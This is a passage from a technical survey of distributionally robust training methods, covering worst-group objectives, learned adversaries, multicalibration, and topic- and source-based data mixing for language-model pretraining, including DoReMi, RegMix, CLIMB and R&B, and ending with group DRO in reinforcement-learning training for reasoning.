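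Errors in the data spoil the result, because they count as another population under the theorem. If corrupted values around −20 replaced part of the majority and made up 1% of the data, the limiting estimate would be −5, halfway between the errors and the minority. That is 15 units from the minority's mean and 5 from the majority's, farther from both than the average-loss estimate of 0.8.

In a second example, on linear regression, the noise may differ between groups, and the limit minimises the largest expected squared error, including the noise. A group that no model could predict well can therefore determine the result, just as the long news sentences did with raw log loss. Both limits also assume unlimited data, but with 10,000 examples and α = 0.001, CVaR depends on only ten of them.

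Methods that don't fix the groups in advance still tend to use some grouping to choose the size of the robustness set. Duchi and Namkoong suggest sorting the training data by the value to be predicted, splitting it into five equal groups, and picking the settings with the lowest loss on held-out examples from the worst group.

### Averaging out noise before taking the worst case

The input-level objective of Duchi and colleagues, mentioned earlier, lets the adversary change how common the inputs X are but not the distribution of the answer Y given X. If the new inputs must make up at least a fraction α of the training distribution, the worst case has the dual form

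min over η of { E_X[(E[ℓ | X] − η)₊]/α + η }.

The only change from the CVaR formula is the inner expectation, which averages the loss over all possible answers to an input before comparing the result with the threshold η.

In next-word prediction, X is the context and Y is the next word. In the earlier example with two possible next words, an adversary that controls only the inputs can make the context more common, but the odds within it stay at nine to one, so the best prediction still assigns the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The objective would still need a baseline, as topic CVaR does. It also doesn't protect against a change of topic that alters the odds of the next word when the context does not reveal the topic.

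In their regression problem, no line through the origin fits the data on both sides of zero, and noise distorts the worst case over individual examples. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, and 15% of them are negative. The target is exactly |x| for negative inputs and |x| plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 for positive inputs. A line with slope 1 has a mean absolute error of 1.00 on the negative inputs, which are the minority, and 0.80 on the majority. The worst 15% of individual examples have a mean error of about 1.89, and three quarters of them are majority points with a lot of noise. If we average out the noise first, 60% of the worst 15% of inputs belong to the minority, and the expected error of that 15% is about 1.16, much closer to the minority's actual error of 1.00.

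Duchi and colleagues present slope 1 as the average-loss solution and a slope near 0 as similarly good for both groups. But at the published noise level, a slope of about 0.67 has a lower average error than slope 1, and at slope 0 the two groups' errors are 0.50 and 0.92. So the example is better evidence about which points each adversary picks than about which line training would choose.

The formula requires the expected loss for every input, but most inputs occur only once. If several people have labelled the same input, one can average the loss over their answers. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected losses of two inputs a distance D apart differ by at most L × D. Their estimator can then shift some of an example's loss to its neighbours, with a penalty that rises with distance, before computing the worst case. This shrinks an isolated high loss but leaves a cluster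 of high losses largely intact. With L = 0 the method becomes average-loss training, and with a very large L it becomes example-level robustness.

With many features, few examples have close neighbours. With n examples and d features, the guaranteed error shrinks at best like n^(−1/(d+1)), so halving it takes 2^(d+1) times as much data, which is 4 times as much for one feature, about 2,000 for ten and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for fifty. The guarantee is probably pessimistic. In simulations with 50 features, the method did worse than example-level robustness only with 100 examples. With more than 1,000, it did better than both example-level robustness and average-loss training.

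Computation is another obstacle. The estimator has a variable for every pair of examples, so a million sentences would require a trillion variables. For text, the distance between inputs would also have to come from an embedding, and the choice of embedding would matter much as the choice of topics does in group DRO.

Duchi and colleagues tested the method on 1,989 human ratings of how similar two words are. On the hardest 5% or so of word pairs, average-loss training did hardly better than random guessing. Example-level robustness cut the error there by nearly half, and the input-level method cut it further. On COMPAS, the data on reoffending, they split the test set in two by each of seven attributes and measured the error in the worse half. The table shows the average-loss error in per cent and the change in percentage points with each robust method:

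| Attribute used for the split | Average loss | Example-level robustness | Input-level robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 37.7 | +10.0 | −1.1 |
| Younger | 44.6 | +4.0 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7 | +9.7 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 | +9.6 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9 | +10.9 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5 | +9.2 | −1.9 |
| Misdemeanour | 37.6 | +9.0 | −1.8 |

The input-level figures use the better of two reported values of L and have margins of error of 0.7 to 1.1 points. The gains over average-loss training are therefore small, and there is no gain on the split with the highest error. The advantage over example-level robustness is large and consistent.

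### Adversaries that have to learn a pattern

Michel and colleagues restrict the adversary by making it a model that has to learn its weights. In their 2021 version, the adversary is a small language model that assigns a probability to each training text together with its label. An example's weight is this probability divided by the probability from a copy fitted to the original data. The adversary trains on the same examples as the classifier, but each counts in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the classifier's loss on that example and τ is a temperature. It therefore raises the probability of texts that resemble those the classifier gets wrong. A pattern that many hard examples share, such as negative reviews lacking the usual "so", is easier to learn than unrelated errors.

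Without any group labels, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 35.0% on the film reviews, about seven percentage points higher than example-level robustness. On the smaller collection of tweets it reached 69.1%, which closed most of the gap between example-level robustness and group DRO with the true groups.

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, replaced the language model with a network that gives each example a score. The weights are the exponentials of the scores, rescaled within each batch, and a Kullback–Leibler penalty keeps them from becoming too uneven. This version also works on images. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent, with a Kullback–Leibler version of example-level robustness for comparison:

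| Training method | Film reviews | Larger tweet collection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.2 / 95.1 | 19.6 / 81.6 | 68.3 / 89.2 | 40.3 / 95.9 |
| Example-level robustness | 28.1 / 92.5 | 17.5 / 81.2 | 72.2 / 90.5 | 43.3 / 95.7 |
| Learned weights | 50.7 / 86.6 | 53.5 / 76.6 | 73.5 / 90.2 | 55.8 / 93.1 |
| Group DRO with true groups | 67.7 / 77.9 | 55.2 / 72.4 | 85.6 / 89.1 | 89.2 / 92.6 |

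On the larger tweet collection, training with the learned weights did almost as well as training with the true groups. On Waterbirds, it beat example-level robustness by no more than the variation between runs. On CelebA, it closed less than a third of the gap between average-loss training and training with the true groups.

The learned adversary is also less sensitive to wrong labels. When Michel and colleagues replaced a tenth of the film-review labels with random ones, average accuracy fell by around 20 points with the example-level methods and around 5 with the learned adversary.

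A large enough adversary network could learn to weight every example separately, which would reproduce example-level robustness. Michel and colleagues suspect that training the adversary and the classifier at the same time prevents this, because the adversary never catches up with the classifier. In a toy experiment, extra updates for the adversary lowered worst-group accuracy, and the drop was greater with larger adversaries. The subsets that the method protects therefore depend on the course of training as well as the objective, and it is hard to state in advance which groups they include.

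The adversaries also help in choosing a model. On validation data for the film reviews, choosing the saved classifier with the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while choosing the one with the lowest loss against the worst of all saved adversaries gave 32%. Choosing with group labels gave 51%. Zhai and colleagues' theorem still applies, so the adversary-based rule depends on an assumption about the groups, namely that the important failures follow a pattern the adversary can learn.

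### Large families of overlapping groups

A modeller can also keep explicit groups but make the list far longer. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* gives an example with two attributes, race and gender, that are independent and evenly split. A classifier accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else:

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
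| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier that rejects every black woman and every white man can pass separate fairness checks by race and by gender. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that common fairness methods often satisfy their constraints on single attributes while substantially violating them on combinations of attributes.

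*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* multiplies a group's share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, and requires the product to be at most γ for every group in the family. If Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below the overall rate, their product is 0.125. Small groups get less protection. At γ = 0.01, a group with 2% of the population can have an acceptance rate 50 points from the overall rate and still meet the condition.

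The family of groups cannot include every subset, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. An example-level adversary picks that same set.

Short of that extreme, a longer list costs surprisingly little data. Take a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, a million examples, and M groups of at least 10,000 examples each. The earlier calculation with Hoeffding's inequality then shows, with 95% confidence, that every group's measured loss is within t = √(ln(40M)/20,000) of its true loss:

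| Family of groups | Number of groups M | Largest error t |
|---|---|---|
| Ten topics | 10 | 0.017 |
| A thousand overlapping groups | 1,000 | 0.023 |
| All combinations of 20 yes-or-no attributes | about 3.5 billion | 0.036 |
| All combinations of 100 yes-or-no attributes | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.075 |
| Every subset of the examples | 2^1,000,000 | 5.9, which is no limit at all |

(A combination may require, exclude or ignore each attribute, so 20 attributes give 3²⁰ groups. Groups with fewer than 10,000 examples drop out.)

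Overlapping groups share examples, unlike separate groups, so the error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. The family of groups can therefore range in complexity from a few topics to all subsets, and the error stays manageable over most of that range.

When the family of groups is infinite, such as all groups that a linear rule can pick out, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of the number of groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* shows that the data needed for a tolerance of ε grows roughly like the VC dimension of the classifiers plus that of the groups, divided by ε². For linear rules over 18 attributes, as in the paper's experiment on crime data, the groups add only 19 to this sum. The VC dimension is unbounded if the family includes all subsets.

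Computation is harder because 10⁴⁷ groups are too many to check one at a time. The paper sets up a game in which a learner proposes classifiers and an auditor searches for the group with the worst violation. The auditor uses the learning heuristics mentioned earlier, so it can miss a group.

### Multicalibration and multi-group learning

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, apply the idea of a large family of groups to predicted probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in the family, up to a tolerance ε.

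Suppose half the loan applicants from a community would repay with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. A bank that predicts 0.6 for all of them is calibrated for the community as a whole, but it underrates the reliable applicants. If the family of groups includes one that separates the two halves, such as applicants with a steady income, the bank has to correct its predictions.

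The algorithm starts with any predictor and looks for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction. It shifts those predictions and repeats the search. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities in squared error, so the process must end. The amount of data required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also contains the factor 1/(ε^5.5 γ^1.5), where γ is now the smallest group's share. With both at 0.1, this factor is ten million. This requirement is an upper bound, so real problems may need much less data.

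Multicalibration avoids the conflict between groups that makes robust training necessary, because the true probabilities satisfy it for all groups at once. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a predictor can achieve it with almost no loss of accuracy if it is allowed to grow somewhat as corrections accumulate. Multicalibration also needs no baseline, since a predictor can be calibrated even on a group whose outcomes are inherently uncertain. But it does not guarantee a low loss. If no group in the family separates reliable applicants from unreliable ones, predicting 0.6 for everyone still meets the requirement.

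Multi-group learning, which Rothblum and Yona and later Tosh and Hsu studied, requires a predictor's loss on every group in the family to be nearly as low as that of the best model for that group in some reference class. One method starts with the best model overall and looks for a group on which another model's loss is at least ε lower than the current predictor's. It adds a rule to use that model for that group, with newer rules overriding older ones, and repeats until no such group remains. Each rule lowers the average loss by at least ε times the group's share of the data. If losses lie between 0 and 1, every group has at least 5% of the data and ε = 0.02, the process ends after at most 1,000 rules.

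In the earlier counterexample to minimax regret, model X had losses of 0 and 1 on two groups and model Z had losses of 0.51 and 0.4, so each did badly on at least one group. A combined predictor can use X for the first group and Z for the second, with losses of 0 and 0.4. However, it must identify the group from the input at prediction time, whereas group DRO needs the groups only during training. Storing many models would also take a lot of space if each were a large language model.

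### Choosing a restriction

The methods differ mainly in what the modeller has to assume:

| Approach | Main assumption | Data and other costs | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed topics or groups | Test data are mixtures of the listed groups | Enough examples in every group | Groups that cut across the list, and changes within groups |
| All large subsets | Hard examples are real and belong to groups that matter | More data as α falls, and very clean data | Groups smaller than α |
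| Worst case over inputs | Expected loss varies smoothly with the input | A guarantee that weakens quickly with more features | Changes in the answer for a given input |
| Learned adversary | Important failures follow a learnable pattern | A second model to train | Failures the adversary does not learn, which are hard to predict |
| Multi-group learning | The family contains the important groups, and inputs reveal membership | Data that grow with the family's complexity, and a hard search | Groups outside the family, and very small groups |
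| Multicalibration | The same as for multi-group learning | The same, with a steep cost for precision | Low accuracy within a group, if the predictions are calibrated |

For text, the natural first step beyond topics is to extend the list of groups to sources, dialects, dates and their combinations. Including them all in one family requires modestly more data. A learned adversary is more useful when a classifier may be relying on a cue that nobody has named, as with the film reviews. It is harder to say how either method would work in pretraining, because the only language models these experiments tried to make robust were the bigram models for autocompletion.

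## Topics and clusters in the training of large language models

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Its developers have to decide how much of each kind of text to include. This decision, called data mixing, requires a list of groups and a rule for weighting them. Group DRO can supply the weights, but most current methods look for the weights that give the best average result or the best scores on particular tests. Their results can show that topics are good units for mixing data, but they provide little evidence on whether training for the worst topic is a good objective.

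### Mixing by source

Developers first used sources such as Wikipedia, books and program code as groups, because that is how they had collected the text. The simplest weights are proportional to the size of each source. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that proportional sampling and equal shares are still strong baselines. Temperature sampling lies between the two. It raises each source's share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two sources at 90% and 10%, T = 1.43 gives 82% and 18%, and T = 3.33 gives 66% and 34%. Developers of multilingual models commonly use values in this range to give rare languages more weight.

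These rules ignore how well a model does on each source. Developers can also tune the proportions by training many models and comparing them on a set of tests, but this takes a lot of compute, and the proportions may then suit only those tests.

### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to set the proportions without any test tasks. Their main experiment used the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, and had three steps:

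1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the sources in their default proportions.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size by group DRO, with the sources as groups and the reference model's loss as the baseline. Record the group weights at every step.
3. Average the recorded weights, sample the training data in those proportions, and train a model with 8 billion parameters in the ordinary way.

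The second step combines the baselined loss of Oren and colleagues with the gradual weight update of Sagawa and colleagues. A neural reference model replaces the bigram models, so that the proxy's loss and the reference model's loss are on a similar scale. In a test with models of 280 million parameters, using the difference between the two losses led to higher accuracy on downstream tasks than favouring either the sources that were hardest for the proxy or those that were easiest for the reference model.

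A source can gain weight just because the proxy and reference models' losses differ on individual tokens, which makes the weights harder to interpret. The update needs losses that are never negative, so the algorithm counts a token as zero whenever the proxy predicts it better than the reference model does. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on half of a source's tokens and 0.5 lower on the other half. The true average difference is 0, but the algorithm computes 0.25.

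The resulting proportions were very different from the defaults:

| Source | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (general web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWebText2 | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |

Scientific papers almost disappear from the training mix, even though the goal is to protect every source. The large model still had a lower perplexity on all 22 sources than a model trained on the default proportions. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text takes few examples to learn and that very unpredictable text leaves little to learn. Extra text of medium difficulty could then help the model with both.

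The next table gives the loss per token of the 8-billion-parameter models:

| Proportions | Worst source | Average over sources |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| From a proxy with 70 million parameters | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| From a proxy with 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| From a proxy with 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

With the 280-million proxy, average accuracy on five downstream tasks rose by 6.5 points. The model matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models added only 8% to the computation.

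DoReMi's proportions were clearly better than the defaults, but the worst-case objective may not be the reason. The loss fell almost as much on average (0.24) as on the worst source (0.25). The Pile's default proportions were also rough guesses, and Xie and colleagues' comparison does not show how much of the improvement a simpler rule would have achieved.

At 1 billion parameters, group DRO produced useful proportions but failed as a way to train the proxy model itself. The proxy did worse than an ordinary model on all 22 sources, and its loss on the worst source was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for the ordinary model. But when Xie and colleagues trained a new model of that size in the ordinary way on the proxy's proportions, its worst-source loss was 1.92 and it beat the default on 19 sources. They suspect that multiplying the losses by weights works less well in large models than sampling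 the data in those proportions.

On a second dataset, with only eight sources, one round of DoReMi did about as well as weighting the sources equally. A second round, starting from the first round's weights, matched proportions that developers had tuned on the same downstream tasks. Xie and colleagues suggest that finer groups, such as clusters, could bring larger gains. They also warn that with very fine groups DRO could put all its weight on a few of the worst examples, which is the problem that topics were supposed to avoid.

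### Searching for good mixtures directly

Most later methods have dropped the worst case. Chen and colleagues define data mixing as the problem

min over w of L_val(θ(w)),

where w is the list of proportions, θ(w) is the model that results from training on them, and L_val is its loss on validation data. The objective is one overall loss. A worst-topic version would use the largest loss on any topic instead.

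RegMix, a method from 2024, trains many small models on different data mixtures, fits a regression that predicts loss from the mixture proportions, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The regression can predict the loss on a particular test as easily as an average loss. Like DoReMi, RegMix assumes that a mixture that is good for small models is also good for large ones.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to clusters in *CLIMB*, the Nemotron-CLIMB method mentioned earlier. They embedded each document, grouped the documents into many small clusters, and discarded the clusters that quality classifiers scored poorly. They then merged neighbouring clusters, which left 21. They searched for proportions in rounds. In each round, they trained small models on some mixtures, updated the predictor, and drew the next mixtures from those with the best predicted scores,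 so they used little computation on bad ones.

Diao and colleagues report that their models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters beat those trained with DoReMi and RegMix by a large margin. However, their search used validation questions from three of the benchmarks in the final evaluation, while DoReMi uses no benchmarks, so the comparison does not show which of these two methods is better when the target is unknown.

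### From sources to topics

A source such as a web crawl contains almost every subject, so changing its share of the training data changes the amount of science and celebrity news together. Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models* (later retitled *Topic Over Source*), compared sources with topics directly. They used SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens from seven sources. They divided its documents into 10,000 clusters and had GPT-4o write a short summary of each. They then grouped these clusters into 300 larger ones, which GPT-4o named and merged into 12 topics, such as science, law and relationships.

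They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, and measured average accuracy on nine benchmarks. With the corpus in its natural proportions it was 43.5%. The table gives the results for the two methods that they applied to both kinds of group:

| Method for setting proportions | Seven sources | Twelve topics |
|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Temperature sampling | 43.8% | 44.7% |

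Topics did better than sources both times, by 0.5 and 0.9 points. This is only modest support for grouping by topic, because there were also more topics than sources, and differences this small could partly reflect chance. Temperature sampling uses only the size of each group, yet on topics it did slightly better than RegMix, which fitted its proportions to the results of many small models.

The best result, 45.2%, came from simply giving more weight to science, relationships and health. But Peng and colleagues had already found, in a separate experiment on the same nine benchmarks, that extra text on these three topics helped the most. Science was also the most common topic in the general-knowledge questions. The gain shows that topics make it convenient to aim training at a known target. A model for answering legal questions might do better with a different mix of topics.

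The topic labels were fairly rough. GPT-4o's first choice of topic matched the assigned one only 57% of the time, although the assigned topic was among its first three choices 81% of the time. Such errors do less harm here than in worst-case training. If a third of the "science" documents were about something else, raising the share of science would have a weaker effect, but no adversary would pick out the mislabelled documents and give them extra weight.

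In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by format as well as by topic. An article about a disease and a forum discussion of the same disease share a topic but differ in format. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats by hand, had a large language model label sample pages, and trained small classifiers on those labels to label 200 billion tokens of web text.

Clustering did not find the formats. Wettig and colleagues measured how closely two sets of labels match on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Twenty-four clusters of document embeddings scored 0.46 against the topics but only 0.13 against the formats, and using 576 clusters hardly changed this. If a model fails on forum posts about every subject, adding more clusters of this kind may therefore never isolate the failure. Clustering had the same limitation with the slang that cut across business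 and sport. To isolate the failure on forum posts, someone has to think of format as a category.

For each grouping, they trained 512 models with 50 million parameters on different mixtures and used RegMix to find proportions that suited two benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (common-sense completions). They allowed no group to become more than 6.5 times as common as in the corpus. Topic CVaR at α ≈ 0.15 allows exactly the same mixtures, but it searches them for the worst test data, whereas Wettig and colleagues searched them for the best training data. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. These are the accuracies in per cent:

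| Groups used to set proportions | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 |
| Clusters | 31.8 | 59.4 | 53.2 |
| Topics | 31.4 | 56.2 | 53.7 |
| Formats | 31.7 | 60.9 | 53.4 |
| Topics and formats | 32.7 | 60.1 | 54.6 |

All the groupings helped on average. The results for clusters, topics and formats are too close to rank, especially since Wettig and colleagues warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise. Combining topics and formats gained a further point, which suggests each carries information the other lacks. The topic mixture lowered accuracy on HellaSwag even though that was one of its two targets, so predictions from small models can fail.

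The data mixtures for the two targets were also very different. The one for MMLU had much more science, history and health, while the one for HellaSwag had more about hobbies and fashion and many more tutorials. No set of proportions is best for every purpose, so a developer who does not know the purpose has to compromise. This is an argument for considering the worst case, but Wettig and colleagues compromised by minimising the average loss on the two benchmarks.

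Part of the benefit of selecting individual pages comes from the resulting mix of topics and formats, and how much depends on the filter. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that keeps the pages with the highest predicted educational value, raised average accuracy from 51.6% to 54.2%. Copying only its proportions of topics and formats, and picking pages at random within them, reached 53.8%, or 84% of the gain. For DCLM-fasttext, a filter that selects text resembling a reference collection, the same procedure recovered only 35% of the gain. Most of that filter's benefit therefore comes from differences between pages of the same topic and format. Selecting pages and adjusting proportions complement each other, since combining FineWeb-Edu with proportions tuned to the benchmarks reached 56.2%.

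But the models with better benchmark scores were worse at predicting other text. Perplexity on held-out text was 12.1 for the model trained on the unfiltered corpus, 14.7 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu and 12.9 for the one trained with the filter's proportions alone. The last two models must be worse at predicting some kinds of text, but we can't tell which kinds from an average over nine benchmarks.

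### Regrouping and reweighting

A better mixture can come from better groups or from better weights. Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each separately with a method called R&B, for "regroup and balance". The first stage replaces the data's original groups with clusters of embeddings. It tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. GEORGE also uses this score.

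Ge and colleagues argue that examples belong in the same cluster if they have similar gradients, meaning that training on them changes the model's parameters in similar ways. Otherwise, swapping examples between two groups could make one of the groups more useful for lowering the evaluation loss. They bound the benefit of such swaps and show that it is zero when the clusters are compact enough and far enough apart. The bound applies to the gradients of the model being trained, and the embeddings serve as a substitute for those gradients.

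The second stage adjusts the shares of the clusters during training. Let p be the clusters' shares of the evaluation data, q their shares of the next training data, and G a table whose entry G_ij is the inner product of the gradients of clusters i and j. This is large if training on one cluster also helps the other. A small training step with learning rate ε lowers the evaluation loss by about

ε · pᵀGq.

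The largest reduction comes from putting all the weight on one cluster. To avoid such extreme shares, R&B adds a term that favours even ones, which leads to

q = softmax(λGp / ‖Gp‖),

where softmax takes the exponential of each entry and rescales the results to add up to 1, and λ controls how uneven the shares can become.

Suppose the evaluation data has equal shares of recipes, restaurants and tax law. The gradients of recipes and restaurants each have an inner product of 2 with themselves and 1.5 with each other. The gradient of tax law has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with the others. At λ = 1, R&B sets the new shares to about 38% for recipes, 38% for restaurants and 23% for tax law. Tax law gets less because training on it doesn't help with the other two topics. R&B would give it the same share even if it had the highest baselined loss of the three, though a worst-case adversary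 would then pick it. R&B is designed to lower the average loss, so it can reduce the share of a topic that a worst-case method would increase.

Ge and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on collections of instructions and answers. The original groups were task categories. The table gives the evaluation loss for five ways of setting the shares:

| Dataset and groups | Equal shares | Skill-It | Aioli | DGA | R&B's gradient rule |
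|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions, original groups | 2.591 | 2.632 | 2.622 | 2.591 | 2.520 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, clusters | 2.454 | 2.812 | 2.488 | 2.453 | 2.381 |
| Its test version, original groups | 2.877 | 2.911 | 2.883 | 2.893 | – |
| Its test version, clusters | 2.871 | 2.881 | 2.947 | 2.871 | 2.859 |
| Dolly, original groups | 2.788 | 2.786 | 2.779 | 2.787 | 2.783 |
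| Dolly, clusters | 2.761 | 2.778 | 2.760 | 2.761 | 2.765 |

(Skill-It, Aioli and DGA are earlier methods that adjust the shares during training.)

On Super-NaturalInstructions, regrouping alone lowered the loss from 2.591 to 2.454 (perplexity 13.3 to 11.6), and adding the gradient rule lowered it to 2.381 (perplexity 10.8). With the original groups, the gradient rule reached 2.520, so regrouping alone reduced the loss about twice as much as reweighting alone on this dataset. Sampling the clusters with equal probability did better than any weighting of the original categories.

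Regrouping lowered the loss in 12 of the 14 comparisons, but the gains were much smaller on the two datasets other than Super-NaturalInstructions, mostly below 0.03. With the clusters on Dolly, the gradient rule did slightly worse than equal shares. Clusters that help one weighting method can also hurt another. On Super-NaturalInstructions, regrouping made Skill-It considerably worse, raising its loss from 2.632 to 2.812, and it also made Aioli considerably worse on the test version.

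The best number of clusters varied from 7 on Dolly to 30 on Super-NaturalInstructions and 100 on its test version. On three of the four datasets where Ge and colleagues varied the number, the loss first fell and then rose as they added clusters. The silhouette score also tracked performance moderately or strongly on three of the four, so it is a first guide that takes little compute, though it can mislead, as it did for GEORGE on CelebA.

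In two further experiments, reweighting added little or had mixed effects. On solutions to difficult mathematics problems, replacing 54 sources with 10 clusters lowered the loss of a model with 500 million parameters from 0.7517 to 0.7449, and the gradient rule brought no further improvement. On 3.8 million pairs of images and captions, the rule raised the average score over 38 tasks from 0.153 to 0.158 with 50 clusters but lowered it from 0.146 to 0.141 with 10. The rule's main advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because it reuses gradients that training computes anyway. On Super-NaturalInstructions it added 0.009% to the computation, compared with nearly 600% for Skill-It.

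R&B provides the clearest evidence that the choice of groups matters for data mixing, although its language models were tiny and the largest gain came from one dataset. Its objective and reported losses are averages, so it does not test worst-topic training. Such a test would keep the topics fixed, train one model to minimize the average loss and another to minimize the loss on the worst topic, and report the loss on every topic. DoReMi comes closest to this among the pretraining methods, but it groups data by source rather than topic. Worst-topic results for pretraining still seem rare in 2026.

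### Difficulty as the group

Worst-group objectives have reappeared at a later stage of training, when developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a standard method, the model makes several attempts at each problem. The update depends on each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, of the rewards for that problem.

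*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics problems by their current difficulty for the model. The method tracks how often at least one of eight attempts at each problem has recently been correct, and sorts the problems by this rate into ten bins, from below 10% to above 90%. A problem changes bins only when its success rate passes the boundary by a margin, so that chance results do not move it back and forth.

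The first method, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a moving average of each bin's mean loss and multiplies the bin's updates by an exponential of that average, up to a cap. Rollout-GDRO changes the number of attempts at each problem instead of these weights. A problem can get between 2 and 12 attempts, but the average stays at 4.

Varying the number of attempts per problem between bins can reduce the noise in training updates. If a bin has variance v and gets n attempts per problem, the noise in its updates is roughly v/n. For a fixed average number of attempts, the total noise is lowest when n is proportional to √v. For example, if two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9 and the average is four attempts, the best allocation is 2 and 6. The average noise is then (1/2 + 9/6)/2 = 1, compared with 1.25 if both bins get four.

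The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems that three Qwen3 models solved at least once in eight attempts, using the best saved version from each run:

| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Both methods improved on GRPO by about five to seven points. Rollout-GDRO did as well as Prompt-GDRO without giving difficult bins larger weights in the objective. Much of the gain could therefore come from directing effort to the problems the model can learn the most from, rather than from a worst-case objective. The scores are averages over benchmarks, so they do not show whether either model became more reliable on a particular subject.

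Sorting problems into bins by difficulty loses part of the benefit of topics, much as grouping them by loss would undo it. A topic stays the same as the model improves, but a problem leaves the lowest bin once the model learns to solve it. The lowest bin will always consist of problems with a success rate below about 10%, however good the model becomes, so performance on that bin does not measure robustness. A guarantee for mixtures of the current bins would also offer little assurance about any future collection of problems. The bins work better as a curriculum for choosing what the model should practise next.

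Checkable answers reduce the danger from bad examples. A garbled sentence keeps a high log loss however long a language model trains on it. In GRPO, if every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards are all equal, so the advantages are all zero. They stay zero however large a weight the problem gets, so an impossible problem cannot dominate training the way a garbled sentence can. This fits Panaganti and colleagues' observation that, early in training, Prompt-GDRO gave partly solved bins more weight than their share of the data, and gave less to problems that the model almost never solved.

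A wrong answer key is more dangerous. Suppose an attempt earns 1 if it matches the key and −1 if it doesn't. Three of four attempts reach the true answer, and the fourth makes a mistake that matches the wrong key. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so the mistaken attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training then makes the mistake more likely, and a large bin weight strengthens the effect. Panaganti and colleagues also acknowledge that estimates of success can be noisy early in training, which could put problems in the wrong bins.

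Panaganti and colleagues do report one worst-group result, from a small separate study of Prompt-GDRO on the MATH benchmark. Single-attempt accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO using class-based groups, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. Prompt-GDRO's weights stayed spread over about 24 groups, so these cannot be the ten difficulty bins of the main experiments. The gain of almost six points over GRPO is encouraging for worst-group training, but it comes from one benchmark, and they leave tests on new mixtures of problems to future work.
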